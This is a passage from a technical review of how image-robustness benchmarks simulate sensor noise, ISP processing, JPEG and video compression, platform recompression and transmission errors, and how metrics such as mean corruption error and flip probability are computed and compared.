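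Noise from real cameras departs further from any simple rule. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) tracks noise through each processing step and reports that, after gamma correction, it no longer rises steadily with brightness. *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* plots noise variance against brightness for finished phone images and finds irregular curves that differ between cameras and colour channels. When Alvar and Bajić (2022), in *Practical Noise Simulation for RGB Images*, fitted the Poisson-Gaussian formula to finished phone images, some scenes gave negative values of *a* or *b*, which are physically impossible. They worked around this by drawing settings from the fitted distributions and redrawing whenever a variance was negative. Their generator is part of the test conditions for JPEG AI, a project to develop a learned compression standard.

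Demosaicing makes the noise in neighbouring pixels correlated. The simplest form estimates a missing green value as the average of four green neighbours. If the neighbours have independent noise of equal strength, the estimate has half as much noise, and that noise has a correlation of 0.5 with each neighbour's. White balance then multiplies the red and blue channels, along with their noise, and the colour matrix mixes the three channels, which makes their errors correlated. Noise reduction removes the finest grain most easily. The remaining noise tends to form broad, soft smears, often with real texture missing around them. JPEG compression removes more of the fine grain.

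The spatial pattern of noise matters because software averages pixels when it shrinks a photograph to fit a classifier, and the classifier's network averages them too. Averaging an 8 by 8 block of pixels with independent noise divides the noise's standard deviation by √64, or 8. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this in a simulation, where 1/64 of the noise variance remained. If processing has merged the noise into blotches of 2 by 2 identical pixels, the block holds only 16 independent values, and the standard deviation is divided by 4. For row noise, it is divided by √8, or about 2.8, because the block contains eight rows. Averaging leaves a colour bias unchanged.

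Two pictures that look equally noisy pixel by pixel at full size can therefore differ greatly at the size a classifier uses. A 12-megapixel photograph is about 4,000 pixels wide, and shrinking it to 224 pixels averages blocks of roughly 18 by 18 pixels, which cuts independent noise about 18-fold. A benchmark that adds noise after shrinking leaves out this averaging, so its noise can be far stronger than a user would encounter. In their ImageNet tests, Kim and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 20 to 44 percent of the full brightness range, or 51 to 112 levels. By the arithmetic behind the table, even the lower figure corresponds to a mid-grey pixel that collected only about 4 electrons.

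### Adding noise before the ISP

A more faithful simulation takes the finished image back to an approximate raw image, adds the noise there and processes the result again. The sequence, which follows the reversal method of Brooks and colleagues, is:

1. Invert the tone curve and the gamma encoding, so that pixel values are again proportional to light.
2. Multiply by the inverse of the colour matrix to return to the sensor's own colours.
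3. Divide out the white-balance gains and the overall brightening.
4. Keep one colour per pixel, in the Bayer pattern.
5. Convert the values to electrons, draw the shot noise, add read noise and row noise, and round.
6. Run the ISP forwards: demosaicing, white balance, colour conversion, gamma and tone mapping, with noise reduction and JPEG if the real camera uses them.

The software imitates a dark scene by dimming the image before step 5. The low-light test in *RAW-Adapter* multiplies raw values by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.4, then adds the noise appropriate to the weaker signal. For extreme darkness, Wei and colleagues divide the raw values by a number between 100 and 300, add noise, and multiply by the same number. The multiplication amplifies picture and noise together, as a high ISO setting would.

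Steps 1 to 3 are difficult because they depend on the camera's settings, which the file rarely records in full. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) had to change the colour matrix, white balance and gain in the method of Brooks and colleagues to suit its own cameras. The choice of gamma curve has a large effect in the shadows. *End-to-end Rain Streak Removal with RAW Images* (2023) inverts gamma with an exponent of 2.4, whereas *Learn to See Faster* (2022) uses 3 because it matched the brightness distribution of its high-speed camera. A stored value of 0.1 becomes 0.004 of full brightness with an exponent of 2.4 and 0.001 with an exponent of 3, a fourfold difference in estimated light. The wrong exponent does little harm to the picture itself, because the software applies the same curve again at the end, but it gives the noise the wrong strength. *Towards Low Light Enhancement with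 RAW Images* (2021) also warns that an inaccurate gamma function causes large errors when software brightens a dark image, and recommends adapting the inverse to each image.

Some simulators model less of the camera's processing. In *LiteKD-Net*, Zhou (2026) undoes only the gamma encoding, adds shot, read and row noise, and then spreads a small part of each pixel's value to its eight neighbours. The spreading imitates leakage between the tiny pixels of a phone sensor and gives the noise some spatial correlation, but it also softens the picture slightly. The method leaves out demosaicing, white balance, colour correction and tone mapping.

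Reversing a camera's processing can't recover saturated highlights or the detail that noise reduction and JPEG compression removed. A single curve also can't undo modern tone mapping, which often brightens a shadow and darkens a window in the same frame. *End-to-end Rain Streak Removal with RAW Images* uses a simple tone curve, which software can invert.

The source image already contains noise, which most simulators ignore. A pixel that collected 100 electrons with a read noise of 3 has a variance of 109. Halving its value to imitate half the light leaves a mean of 50 and a variance of 27. A real exposure at 50 electrons would have a variance of 59, so the software should add 32. If it treats the source as noise-free and adds the full 59, the total is 86, or 46 percent too much. When the image is dimmed to a tenth, the same mistake is almost harmless because the excess is only about 6 percent.

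*Rawgment* (Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues, 2022) derives this correction and tests it on bursts of real photographs of a colour chart. Ignoring the noise already in the source image did little harm after strong dimming but produced a visible mismatch with the real photographs after mild dimming. The corrected images matched in both cases. The paper also corrects blurred images, because averaging pixels along a streak smooths out read noise that a single real exposure would have kept. Rim and colleagues saw the same kind of loss when they averaged many frames to simulate motion blur. The correction needs a noise model for the camera that took the source image, which isn't available for photographs from the web. It also can't make a noisy image clean, so it can't be used to brighten a dark image, which would require subtracting noise whose exact values are unknown.

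### Calibrating a camera

The constants *a* and *b* come from measurement. Wei and colleagues photograph a white sheet of paper under even light at several brightnesses and plot the variance of the pixel values against their typical value. The slope of the line through these points is the gain. They also take *bias frames*, pictures with the lens cap on and the shortest possible exposure. The average of each colour channel in a bias frame gives the colour bias, the averages of the rows give the row noise, and the remainder is read noise. The read noise had more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would produce. For one camera, using a heavier-tailed distribution raised the *R*² of the fit from 0.886 to 0.972.

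Yoshimura and colleagues photographed a colour chart 100 times in quick succession and measured how each pixel varied over time, so they did not need a perfectly even surface. At each of three gain settings, a straight line fitted their readings with an *R*² of about 0.98.

Noise settings measured on one camera may not suit another. In *Hybrid Event-Frame Sensors* (2025), Lu, Messikommer and colleagues calibrated chips that combine ordinary pixels with pixels that report only changes in brightness, and found that the mixed layout makes row noise more pronounced. Simulators for many cameras therefore vary the settings. *MSSIDD* (2024) simulates several sensors, with shot and read noise as functions of ISO. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) draws the strengths of shot, read and row noise at random from wide ranges and adds an error in the black level.

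Many researchers skip calibration and use the values of *a* and *b* that come with raw files in the DNG format. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, tested how good these ready-made profiles are. They calibrated four cameras: the main and telephoto cameras of an iPhone 11 Pro, a Sony RX100 IV compact and a Sony A7R III with a larger sensor. At each ISO setting, they took ten pictures in complete darkness and pairs of pictures of a plain white board at many exposures. Subtracting one picture of a pair from the other cancels the board and leaves the noise, from which they fitted the line of variance against brightness.

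The Sony profiles, which Adobe supplies, agreed closely with this calibration. On the iPhone, *a* stopped rising at high ISO settings in both Apple's profile and Bhatt and Kaiser's own measurements, although it must rise with the gain. They found the cause by photographing textured scenes at the same settings. These photos were clearly noisier than those of the plain board, because the phone smooths uniform areas, including standard calibration targets, even in its raw files. This smoothing cannot be switched off.

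They therefore assumed that *a* follows a power law,

$$a = k\cdot \mathrm{ISO}^{m}$$

and set *k* and *m* for each colour channel from textured pictures at two middle ISO settings. For the iPhone cameras they also replaced the constant *b* with randomly chosen dark pictures, which contain every kind of noise that doesn't depend on light. This made no difference on the Sonys. With the finished models they added noise to raw photographs of 30 new scenes, taken at each camera's lowest ISO setting, and published the 6,602 resulting files as the SNIC dataset. Starting from low-ISO raw files avoids most of the trouble with reversing an ISP and with noise already in the source.

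### Measuring fidelity

The simplest check compares how noise variance changes with brightness in real and simulated images, as Yoshimura and colleagues did. It works best on raw images, where the expected relationship is a straight line. A more general check measures how much the distributions of real and simulated noise differ. *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. Its noise model is a chain of reversible functions trained to turn real noise into plain Gaussian noise. Running the chain backwards generates new noise for a given clean image, camera and ISO setting.

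On finished images from five phones, this learned model had a divergence of 0.044, compared with 0.091 for Gaussian noise of equal variance everywhere. Noise whose variance grows linearly with brightness was only slightly better than the Gaussian noise, at 0.088, because variance is no longer linear in brightness after the ISP. Noise Flow, a learned model designed for raw images, was worse than the Gaussian noise, at 0.198.

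These figures overstate the accuracy of any model that matches the overall distribution of noise values, because they compare histograms of individual values and don't measure whether the noise forms specks or blotches. The training and test patches also came from the same photographs, so the figures are weak evidence of how the model would perform on a new phone. The dataset's images came from raw files processed with simplified software, so the model couldn't learn the smearing that a phone's own noise reduction causes.

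Training a denoising network on simulated noise tests the simulation in a way that is sensitive to spatial pattern. Wei and colleagues trained the same network on differently simulated noise and measured its PSNR on real photographs with exposures 100 to 300 times too short. At a factor of 250, the usual Poisson-Gaussian simulation, which approximates shot noise as Gaussian, gave 35.67 dB. Drawing true Poisson noise raised this to 37.27 dB, making the read noise heavier-tailed raised it to 38.20, and adding colour bias raised it to 40.44. Row noise and quantization together added only 0.16 dB, bringing the result to 40.60, level with the 40.59 from training on real image pairs. Most of the improvement therefore came from simulating a tint and a few extreme pixels, both of which matter much less in ordinary light.

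Bhatt and Kaiser ran NAFNet, a denoising network that another team had trained on phone photographs, on real and simulated versions of the same scenes. The network would do equally well on both if the simulation were perfect, so they measured the gap between simulated and real noise as the difference in PSNR.

| Camera | Gap with the ready-made profile (dB) | Gap with the SNIC model (dB) | Reduction |
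|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 11 Pro, main | 5.33 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| iPhone 11 Pro, telephoto | 3.73 | 1.73 | 53.6% |
| Sony RX100 IV | 0.36 | 0.29 | 19.4% |
| Sony A7R III | 1.36 | 1.31 | 3.7% |

The paper's headline reduction of 54 to 64 percent applies only to the two iPhone cameras, whose profiles were badly wrong. Calibration brought almost no improvement on the A7R III. The network also removed simulated noise better than real noise on every camera. On the iPhone's main camera, the remaining gap of 1.89 dB means that real noise left about 55 percent more squared error than simulated noise. The test scenes also supplied the textured pictures for tuning, so the gap could be larger on new scenes.

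### Does the type of noise change which model wins?

Denoising scores don't show whether realistic noise would change the ranking of classifiers or detectors. A direct test would add raw-space noise and independent sRGB noise of equal strength to the same images, run the same models on both versions and compare the rankings. There is little evidence of this kind, as the closest studies either test models on only one kind of noise or deal with training instead of testing.

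Kim and colleagues ranked 1,174 ImageNet classifiers before and after adding independent Gaussian noise. One climbed 506 places, from 1,075th to 569th. It is a vision transformer, a network that first cuts the image into square patches, and its patches are 32 pixels wide. The version with 16-pixel patches climbed 375 places. Kim and colleagues attribute the larger patches' advantage to averaging, because doubling a patch's width cuts the variance of independent noise to a quarter. By the same reasoning, it would cut the variance of row noise only to half and leave a colour bias unchanged, so large patches should help less on a sensor with strong banding. Kim and colleagues say they did not test sensor-specific artefacts.

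The raw-space studies have the opposite limitation, because they do not test sRGB noise. In *RAW-Adapter*, detectors trained on normal raw images lost about 5 to 8 points of mean average precision when the benchmark added shot, read and quantization noise. Their ranking also changed. A detector that took raw images directly was last of four on clean images, with 87.7, but tied for first under noise, with 82.9. The best clean score was only 88.7, so a small difference could reverse the order. *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (2024) tested ImageNet classifiers on simulated raw images at several noise levels and found that its own pre-training method made them more robust.

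Yoshimura and colleagues come closest to a comparison, although they varied the training images. They trained a person detector on easy scenes with random changes in brightness, contrast and colour, and tested it on 2,800 real photographs of very dark or high-contrast scenes, about half with strong camera shake. When the ISP was only a gamma curve, average precision was 19.3 with these changes made after the ISP and 40.9 with them made before it. Adding calibrated noise raised the score to 43.5, and allowing for the noise already in the source images raised it to 44.6. Realistic noise therefore improved detection on real images by 3.7 points, much less than the 21.6 points gained by making the changes before the ISP.

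The paper's claim to have doubled accuracy depends on that bare ISP. When the training augmentations also included blur, the conventional method scored 46.8 with an elaborate, expert-tuned ISP, and the best version of the raw-space method scored 48.3.

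## Simulating compression, resizing and transmission errors

### How JPEG discards detail

Blur and noise come from optics and electronics, so a benchmark can only model them. JPEG compression is itself software, which means that a benchmark can run the same program as a phone or a website. The program works in six steps:

1. It converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
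2. It usually halves the width and height of the colour channels, because people see fine colour detail poorly. This step is *chroma subsampling*.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
4. A *discrete cosine transform* rewrites each block as 64 coefficients. The first records the block's average, and the others record patterns that range from broad gradients to fine stripes.
5. *Quantization* divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.
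6. Lossless coding packs these numbers, many of them now zero, into a small file.

Steps 2 and 5 cause nearly all the damage. To open the file, a decoder multiplies each whole number by its step size *q*, so a coefficient *c* comes back as

$$\hat c = q\cdot \mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

The step sizes come from a table, which has larger steps for finer patterns. The quality setting *Q* scales the whole table. In libjpeg, a widely used JPEG library, the scaling factor is 50/*Q* for quality below 50 and 2 − *Q*/50 for 50 and above, and no step can exceed 255. The example below applies the sample table in the JPEG standard to four brightness coefficients.

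| Coefficient | Original value | Quality 85 | Quality 25 | Quality 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block average | 200 | 200 (step 5) | 192 (step 32) | 228 (step 114) |
| Broad gradient | −50 | −51 (step 3) | −44 (step 22) | −79 (step 79) |
| Medium stripes | 30 | 28 (step 7) | 48 (step 48) | 0 (step 171) |
| Finest pattern | 12 | 0 (step 30) | 0 (step 198) | 0 (step 255) |

The first coefficient is eight times the difference between the block's average brightness and mid-grey. At quality 7, JPEG rounds it to a multiple of 114, which equals about 14 brightness levels out of 255. A smooth sky can then change only in jumps of that size from one block to the next, so it breaks up into visible squares. Since the error depends on what each block contains, *DiffEM* (2025) concludes that additive noise cannot model JPEG damage.

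### Exact simulation with unusual settings

A simulated JPEG file can match a real one exactly, but only if the benchmark uses the same encoder, quantization tables, chroma subsampling and quality setting. The quality setting alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses, because the tables also affect the result. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) describes earlier work in which a network learned tables that preserved as much accuracy as possible after compression.

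*TrueFake* (Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato, 2025) provides estimates of the JPEG quality used by Facebook, X and Telegram, based on 60,000 photographs and AI-generated images that were uploaded to these platforms and then downloaded. The table compares these estimates with the settings in yamle's copy of the ImageNet-C code. The last column gives the size of the quantization steps relative to those at quality 50, calculated with the libjpeg formula.

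| Source | JPEG quality | Relative step size |
|---|---|---|
| X | 87 | 0.26 |
| Telegram | 85 | 0.30 |
| Facebook | 61 to 92 | 0.78 to 0.16 |
| ImageNet-C code, levels 1 to 5 | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | 2.0, 2.8, 3.3, 5.0, 7.1 |
| Same code, 64-pixel images | 65, 58, 50, 40, 25 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Same code, images up to 32 pixels | 80, 65, 58, 50, 40 | 0.4 to 1.25 |

Even the mildest JPEG setting in the full-size ImageNet-C rounds image data nearly seven times as coarsely as Telegram does, and 2.6 times as coarsely as Facebook does at its worst. Image size widens the gap, because ImageNet-C compresses pictures at the classifier's input size, where each damaged block is 8 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. Facebook compresses pictures up to 720 pixels wide. Shrinking a 720-pixel-wide picture to 224 pixels for the classifier reduces each block to about 2.5 pixels wide, and the averaging removes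 some of the damage.

ImageNet-C's JPEG test is thus a stress test, using compression strengths that images would rarely undergo in one upload to these three platforms. *So-Fake* (2025) collected authentic images from several social networks and found that JPEG was dominant on all of them, but that its quality differed noticeably between platforms.

### Images compressed more than once

The "clean" ImageNet photographs are mostly JPEG files already, so a compression test on them measures how additional compression affects models trained on compressed pictures. The results may not apply to a robot that feeds uncompressed frames to its model.

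Saving the picture a second time changes almost nothing if the software keeps the same blocks and the same quality, because every coefficient is already a multiple of its step. In the example above, the step at quality 25 is 48, so the value 48 stays at 48. Cropping or resizing the picture between saves moves the block boundaries, so the second save adds new errors to those from the first.

ImageNet-C adds another round of compression because its makers distribute the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, measured the effect on two versions of the classifier Inception v3, one trained normally and one trained on images with Gaussian noise. Each version classified both the distributed files and copies that the ImageNet-C code had corrupted in memory, without the extra compression.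 The table gives accuracy in percent, with the first two rows averaged over the five severity levels.

| Corruption | Normal, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Normal, stored files | Noise-trained, stored files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| Contrast, level 1 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Fog, level 1 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 |

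Training with noise improved results by 27 points on freshly generated Gaussian noise but by less than 4 on the stored version. For contrast and fog, the model that did better on the fresh images did worse on the stored files at levels 1 to 3. The file format, which was not meant to be part of the test, therefore changed the ranking.

JPEG quantization makes the result for noise plausible. The mildest Gaussian noise in yamle has a standard deviation of about 20 brightness levels in each channel. Saving at quality 85 with chroma subsampling would round about 97 percent of the noise's fine colour coefficients to zero, so a model trained on independent noise would be tested on a different pattern. JPEG may not explain the whole gap, because the fresh and stored images may also have differed in resolution. ImageNet-C comes in several sizes, and Inception v3 takes larger images than most classifiers.

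*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) responded to the problem by scoring models twice on most corruptions, once on images corrupted in memory and once on the stored files. CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version, avoids the problem by storing pixel values without compression.

Repeated compression also affects evaluations of video *codecs*, the programs that compress and decompress video. *A Camera-Native Talking-Head Video Dataset for Various Computer Vision Tasks* (2026) compressed 117 clips with the VP8 codec, as a video-call application would, and then measured how efficiently newer codecs compressed them. The bitrate needed for a given quality, relative to a baseline, rose by 7.1 percentage points for AV1 and 7.7 for H.266, but barely changed for H.265. The efficiency ranking of the three stayed the same.

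### Resizing as a corruption

Nearly every vision system resizes its input, and the result depends on the filter. Suppose software halves the width of an image made of alternating black and white columns. *Nearest-neighbour* resizing keeps every second column, so the image turns entirely black or entirely white. A *box filter* averages each pair of columns and gives an even grey. Skipping pixels can create false patterns, known as *aliasing*. Filters that prevent aliasing average over a wider area of the original image the more they shrink it.

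When most software averages pixels to shrink a picture, it averages their stored values instead of the light they represent. The resulting grey is usually too dark, so fine bright patterns darken. Simulated blur streaks darken for the same reason.

The filter also determines how much noise reaches the model. Shrinking a large photograph removes most independent noise only if the filter averages every pixel. Bilinear resizing without antialiasing blends only the four pixels nearest each sampling point, so it can cut the noise by half at most. Switching image libraries could improve a model's accuracy on noisy photographs more than changing the network would.

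ImageNet-C covers resizing only through pixelation. The yamle software shrinks the picture to between 60 and 25 percent of its width, then enlarges it again, using a box filter for both steps. At level 5 this leaves flat squares of 4 by 4 pixels. Most viewers and websites enlarge pictures with smoother filters such as bicubic, which produce soft edges. A model could do well on pictures with flat squares and badly on soft enlargements, or the reverse.

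Ordinary resizing and recompression can greatly affect tasks that depend on fine traces in an image. *Déjà VAE* (2026) tests detectors of AI-generated images on Chameleon, a collection in which size and shape help to identify the fakes. Giving the fakes the sizes of real images removed that clue, but it also required resizing them and saving them again as JPEGs at quality 75. A control version used the same resizing factor and JPEG settings but kept the original shape, and it reproduced most of every detector's loss in performance. Without the control, a reader could have attributed the whole loss to the missing clue. The control changes resizing and compression together, so it can't separate their effects.

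### Video codecs and lost packets

Video compression also predicts some frames from others. *Lost in Transmission* (2022) explains that the H.264 codec stores a few complete *keyframes* and uses similarities between frames to compress the rest. For each block in a predicted frame, the encoder records where in another frame to copy from and stores a quantized correction. Damage in one frame can therefore spread to the next.

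In *average bitrate* mode, the encoder targets a fixed number of bits per second, so a quiet scene can look almost perfect while a fast pan breaks into visible blocks. In *constant rate factor* (CRF) mode, it targets steadier quality and lets the bitrate vary. A higher CRF means stronger compression. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), a benchmark for software that estimates movement between frames, uses both modes. Its five severity levels are CRF 23, 30, 37, 44 and 51, or bitrates that halve at each level from 25 to about 1.6 megabits per second.

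The effect of compression also depends on the codec. *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (2024) tested person detection on compressed drone video. As the bitrate fell, detection performance collapsed quickly with H.264 but declined more gradually with VP9 and H.265.

Compressing each frame separately as a JPEG is a common shortcut for simulating video compression. Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, tested it on detectors of manipulated face videos. They trained the same network either on H.264 video at several compression strengths or on JPEG versions of the same uncompressed frames, with JPEG qualities chosen to match H.264's average PSNR. They then tested both on H.264 video at CRF 40, measuring the area under the ROC curve, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation of real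 and fake. H.264 training scored 7.48 points higher (95 percent interval 5.12 to 9.94), averaged over three training runs and over training sets with and without the strongest compression.

Even with the average matched, PSNR varied more between face crops for H.264 than for JPEG, with standard deviations of 2.01 dB and 0.79 dB at the strongest setting. Aliyev and Rustamov caution that they compared two ways of making training data, not codecs in isolation, because the face crops also differed slightly in position. The result is still good evidence against the shortcut, at least for a task that depends on faint traces. Object recognition may be less sensitive.

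A transmission error in a video can spread to later frames, which has no counterpart in separate JPEG files. A network carries video in packets, each holding a frame or part of one. *Tokenized Joint Source-Network Coding for Loss-Resilient Video Streaming* (2026) notes that losing a packet can damage far more than the packet contained, because later data depend on earlier data. If a video has a keyframe every 30 frames and loses part of the first frame after a keyframe, the error can persist through the 28 frames left before the next one. *Lost in Transmission* found apparent examples in Kinetics-400, a standard collection of action videos, where smeared patches followed the movement in the picture. These smears look quite different from the JPEG blocks and pixelation in ImageNet-C.

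The visible result depends on how the receiver handles the loss. *ReVo* (2026), a video-call system that transmits depth as well as colour, compared three methods on four seconds of network traffic with packet loss of up to 67 percent. When the first predicted frame of a group went missing, one method froze the picture until the group ended. Another estimated the missing frame, but its errors grew from frame to frame. ReVo froze for one frame and reconstructed the rest. The first method scored higher than the second on SSIM, a measure of similarity to the original, probably because the speakers hardly moved. For a robot that has to avoid a moving person, a frozen picture could be much worse.

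A benchmark therefore needs to specify the receiver as well as the loss rate. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021) applies H.265 compression, bit errors and packet loss to two sets of action videos, and so covers the transfer stage, which ImageNet-C omits. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* also flips bits in the compressed video, but calls this a "diagnostic proxy" for real link failures.

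### Imitating social platforms

Social platforms compress pictures with unpublished settings that change over time. In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna and colleagues inferred some of the resizing rules from the files the platforms returned. Facebook reduced images to a maximum width of 720 pixels and X to 1,200, while Telegram limited the height to 800. X left images of up to 768 by 768 pixels untouched.

The detector NPR, which detects traces of enlargement in tiny groups of pixels, recognised 43 percent of the 512-pixel images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. It recognised the same share after X had returned them unchanged, but only 8 percent after Facebook and 6 percent after Telegram. Neither Facebook nor Telegram resizes images this small, so compression probably caused the loss. CLIP-D, which relies on broader features and was trained on images with JPEG damage, fell only from 88 to 86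 percent on the Facebook copies.

Uploading large video collections is slow and subject to quotas, so Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, built an emulator for video platforms. It compares a small set of original videos with the copies that a platform returns. For each video, it records the new resolution and raises the H.264 CRF setting from 21 until the encoded file's bitrate is no higher than that of the platform's copy. It then averages the CRF values for each output resolution and applies these averages to new videos.

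To test the emulator, Montibeller and colleagues trained four networks to recognise five kinds of face manipulation. They fine-tuned each network on either real uploads or emulated ones, then tested it on videos that Facebook or YouTube had processed. Networks trained only on unshared videos missed many more fakes. Fine-tuning on emulated videos restored performance about as well as fine-tuning on real uploads. The main exception was a manipulation method called NeuralTextures on YouTube, where networks fine-tuned on emulated videos caught fewer fakes but also mistook fewer real videos for fakes. The researchers suspect that the fixed decision threshold caused this difference.

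A repeat in 2025 gave similar results on Bluesky but less consistent ones on Facebook and YouTube, where quotas limited validation to 50 videos of each kind instead of 140. Resampling 54 videos of one resolution showed that the CRF estimate stabilized with about 30. Using one CRF per resolution is still a simplification, since platforms compress some content more than other content. The experiment also supports emulation for training more than for testing, because it doesn't compare a detector's score on emulated videos with its score on real uploads of the same videos.

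People also forward pictures repeatedly. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes how AI-GenBench's evaluation procedure imitates this with up to three rounds of JPEG compression at varying quality. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) instead sent 20,000 images through eight real platforms, between two and six times each. Real transmission includes undocumented processing, but nobody can repeat the test exactly once a platform changes its software.

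### Combined faults and their order

A real photograph usually has several faults at once, and they arise in a fixed order: blur, noise, ISP processing, resizing and compression. Reversing two steps can change the picture considerably. Blurring an image after adding noise weakens the noise, and a uniform blur along 16 pixels cuts independent noise to a quarter of its standard deviation. Noise added after JPEG compression keeps the fine grain that the compression would have removed. Two ordinary blurs give the same result in either order, except for rounding and at the edges of the picture, because both are linear filters.

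One fault can also make another stronger or weaker. Noise is hard to predict from frame to frame, so a video encoder with a fixed bitrate uses data to encode it and has less for the objects. Blur has the opposite effect because smooth areas need less data. A test that applies noise and compression to separate copies of a video can't show this interaction.

Platforms then process the picture again. According to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025), they typically convert the file format, resize the picture, enhance it and compress it as JPEG. A shared phone photograph may therefore be resized and compressed twice, with sharpening or other enhancement in between.

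Most robustness suites apply one fault at a time. Hendrycks and Dietterich did so in ImageNet-C, apart from the light compression of the stored files, and so did Becker and colleagues in COCO-Degradation, their object-detection benchmark. This is partly because testing every pair of ImageNet-C's corruption types in a fixed order would take 2,625 conditions instead of 75. Single faults also make it easier to find the cause of a failure.

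The combined effect of several faults isn't always the sum of their separate effects, though. *SynGallery* (2026) trained a system to recognise paintings from computer-generated gallery scenes and tested it on visitors' photographs. Adding JPEG damage to the training scenes lowered its retrieval score by 0.2 points, noise with reduced resolution by 1.7, and motion blur by 2.9. All of them together lowered it by 3.8, less than the sum of 4.8. Each kind of damage also made the scenes less similar to the visitors' photographs, as measured by a separate image-analysis network, even though those photographs contained such faults. Adding generic faults that occur in the target images therefore doesn't guarantee realism.

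One compromise is to run every test image through a complete processing chain with ordinary settings and strengthen one fault at a time. This keeps the number of conditions at 75 and still lets failures be traced to their cause. Each fault also appears alongside the noise, resizing and compression that would accompany it in a real camera.

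## Severity levels, the choice of conditions and the final score

Testing a classifier on ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates. Researchers usually combine them into a single score, and how they do this can affect which model scores best.

### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates over the five severity levels of a corruption, then divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For a classifier *f* and a corruption *c*, the *corruption error* (CE) is

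$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

where *E* is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong at severity level *s*. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

The division puts easy and hard corruptions on a common scale but gives them different weights. AlexNet's average error was 56.5 percent under brightness changes and 92.3 percent under impulse noise, so a one-point drop in a model's error under brightness changes improves mCE 1.6 times as much as a one-point drop under impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline can be used, even one that is always wrong, which would turn mCE into a plain average of error rates. But a new baseline changes the weights, so it can reverse the ranking of two models with similar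 scores.

A model can get a good mCE just by being accurate on clean images. *Relative mCE* counts only the errors that corruption adds. It is the average over the 15 types of

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The table compares two classifiers from the 2019 results. VGG-19+BN is the network VGG-19 with batch normalization, which rescales signals between layers. Lower values are better in every row.

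| Measure | VGG-19+BN | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images (%) | 25.8 | 30.2 |
| mCE | 81.6 | 84.7 |
| Relative mCE | 111.1 | 103.9 |
| Mean CE for pixelation and JPEG | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| Highest CE of any type | 94 | 91 |
| Highest average error of any type (%) | 81 | 84 |

VGG-19+BN makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, while ResNet-18 loses less of its clean accuracy. Someone choosing between them for a product should care more about the total number of mistakes. Relative mCE is better for judging whether robustness has improved by more than clean accuracy alone would explain. By this measure, robustness had not improved from AlexNet to ResNet-50, which had a much better mCE, at 76.7, but a worse relative mCE, at 105.0.

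Relative mCE becomes erratic for corruptions that reduced AlexNet's accuracy only a little. AlexNet lost 13 percentage points under brightness changes and 49 under impulse noise, so an extra point lost under brightness changes counts nearly four times as much as one lost under impulse noise. Under JPEG compression, where AlexNet lost 17 points, the small network SqueezeNet reached a relative CE of 229.

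Object detection has similar measures that do not use AlexNet. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* averages a detector's precision score over all corruptions and levels, and ranks detectors by this average. It also divides the average by the clean score. On the COCO dataset, Cascade R-CNN had a higher average under corruption than Faster R-CNN (20.1 against 18.2) but kept slightly less of its clean score (49.7 against 50.2 percent).

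Relative measures can also reverse a conclusion about which images corruption affects most. *CrowdCC*, the crowd-counting benchmark, tests 26 models under 23 corruptions on 2,432 images from four datasets. Corruption added an average of 32 people to the counting error in the most crowded quarter of the images and 5 in the least crowded quarter. As a share of the crowd, however, the added error was 4.3 percent in the most crowded quarter and 8.7 percent in the least crowded.

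### Flip probability

A model that keeps changing its answer from one video frame to the next is hard to use, even if its average accuracy is good. To measure this, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, which contains sequences of more than 30 slightly different versions of a photograph. In one kind of sequence, for example, the picture slides sideways by one pixel at a time. For *m* sequences of *n* frames, the *flip probability* is

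$$\mathrm{FP}^f=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left[f\big(x_j^{(i)}\big)\neq f\big(x_{j-1}^{(i)}\big)\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Noise sequences have no natural order, so there the formula compares each noisy frame with the clean first frame. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the *flip rate*.

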